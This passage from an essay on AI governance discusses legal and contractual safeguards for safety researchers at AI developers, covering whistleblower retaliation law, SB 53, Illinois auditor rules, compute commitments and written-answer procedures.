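The law can deal with a dismissal much more easily than with lost access, because a dismissal has a date, a letter and usually a reason. In a 2006 discrimination case, the US Supreme Court said that a supervisor's failure to invite an employee to lunch is normally too trivial to count as retaliation, but that excluding the employee from a weekly training lunch important to their career might count. A safety researcher who is no longer invited to launch meetings is closer to the training lunch example. To win, the researcher would have to show that the meetings mattered, that the exclusion was deliberate, and that a legally protected report was one of the reasons for it.

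A team leader who loses compute in a reorganisation has an even weaker claim. Managers will have a business reason for the reorganisation, which will also affect people who never complained, and the leader may never have made a formal report. Leike's long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, for example, is hard to reduce to a single dated disclosure.

SB 53 covers part of collective instruction. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and LawAI observes that employees can for the first time correct what their company has published about its safety framework, although only to the authorities. But an official account can be accurate but incomplete, and no law forbids a company from calling a closure "streamlining" or an attack a "warning shot".

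### Audits, budgets and written answers

Outside auditors could check some of what whistleblower law misses. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the audit report must cover internal controls and governance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license such auditors.

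An auditor who sees meeting records could check whether safety staff received test results in time to object. But the Illinois audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so an auditor might not look at meetings the framework doesn't cover. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and Peter's case at the British bank showed that an audit firm's report may do little to help a critic.

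A developer could protect a safety team's budget by writing it into its published framework. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, but the promise was not legally binding. If a company instead committed in its framework to give safety research at least 5% of its current computing capacity each quarter, breaking that commitment would violate SB 53, and any employee could report the violation. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine, at most $1 million, might be less than the cost of the computing capacity, so bad publicity would probably be the stronger deterrent.

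A guaranteed written answer would require even fewer resources. The decision-maker would have to restate the concern in words its author accepts, then answer it with reasons before the model's release. Restating the concern makes it harder for managers to shift the discussion to the employee's personality. It also leaves a record that someone who joins two years later can compare with the official account.

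Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews before a senior official replies in writing. Some staff have still reported fearing reprisals for using the procedure, so a written procedure does not by itself make colleagues friendlier, though it does prevent managers from leaving an objection unanswered.

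Safety researchers with several job offers can negotiate for these safeguards without waiting for Congress. A candidate to lead a safety team could ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed share of compute, a role in launch decisions and a written answer to every objection. If the company broke its promise, the new leader could sue for breach of contract without having to prove intent to retaliate. Only a few people have that much bargaining power, but the safeguards they obtain would also help the junior staff and contractors whose concerns they pass on.
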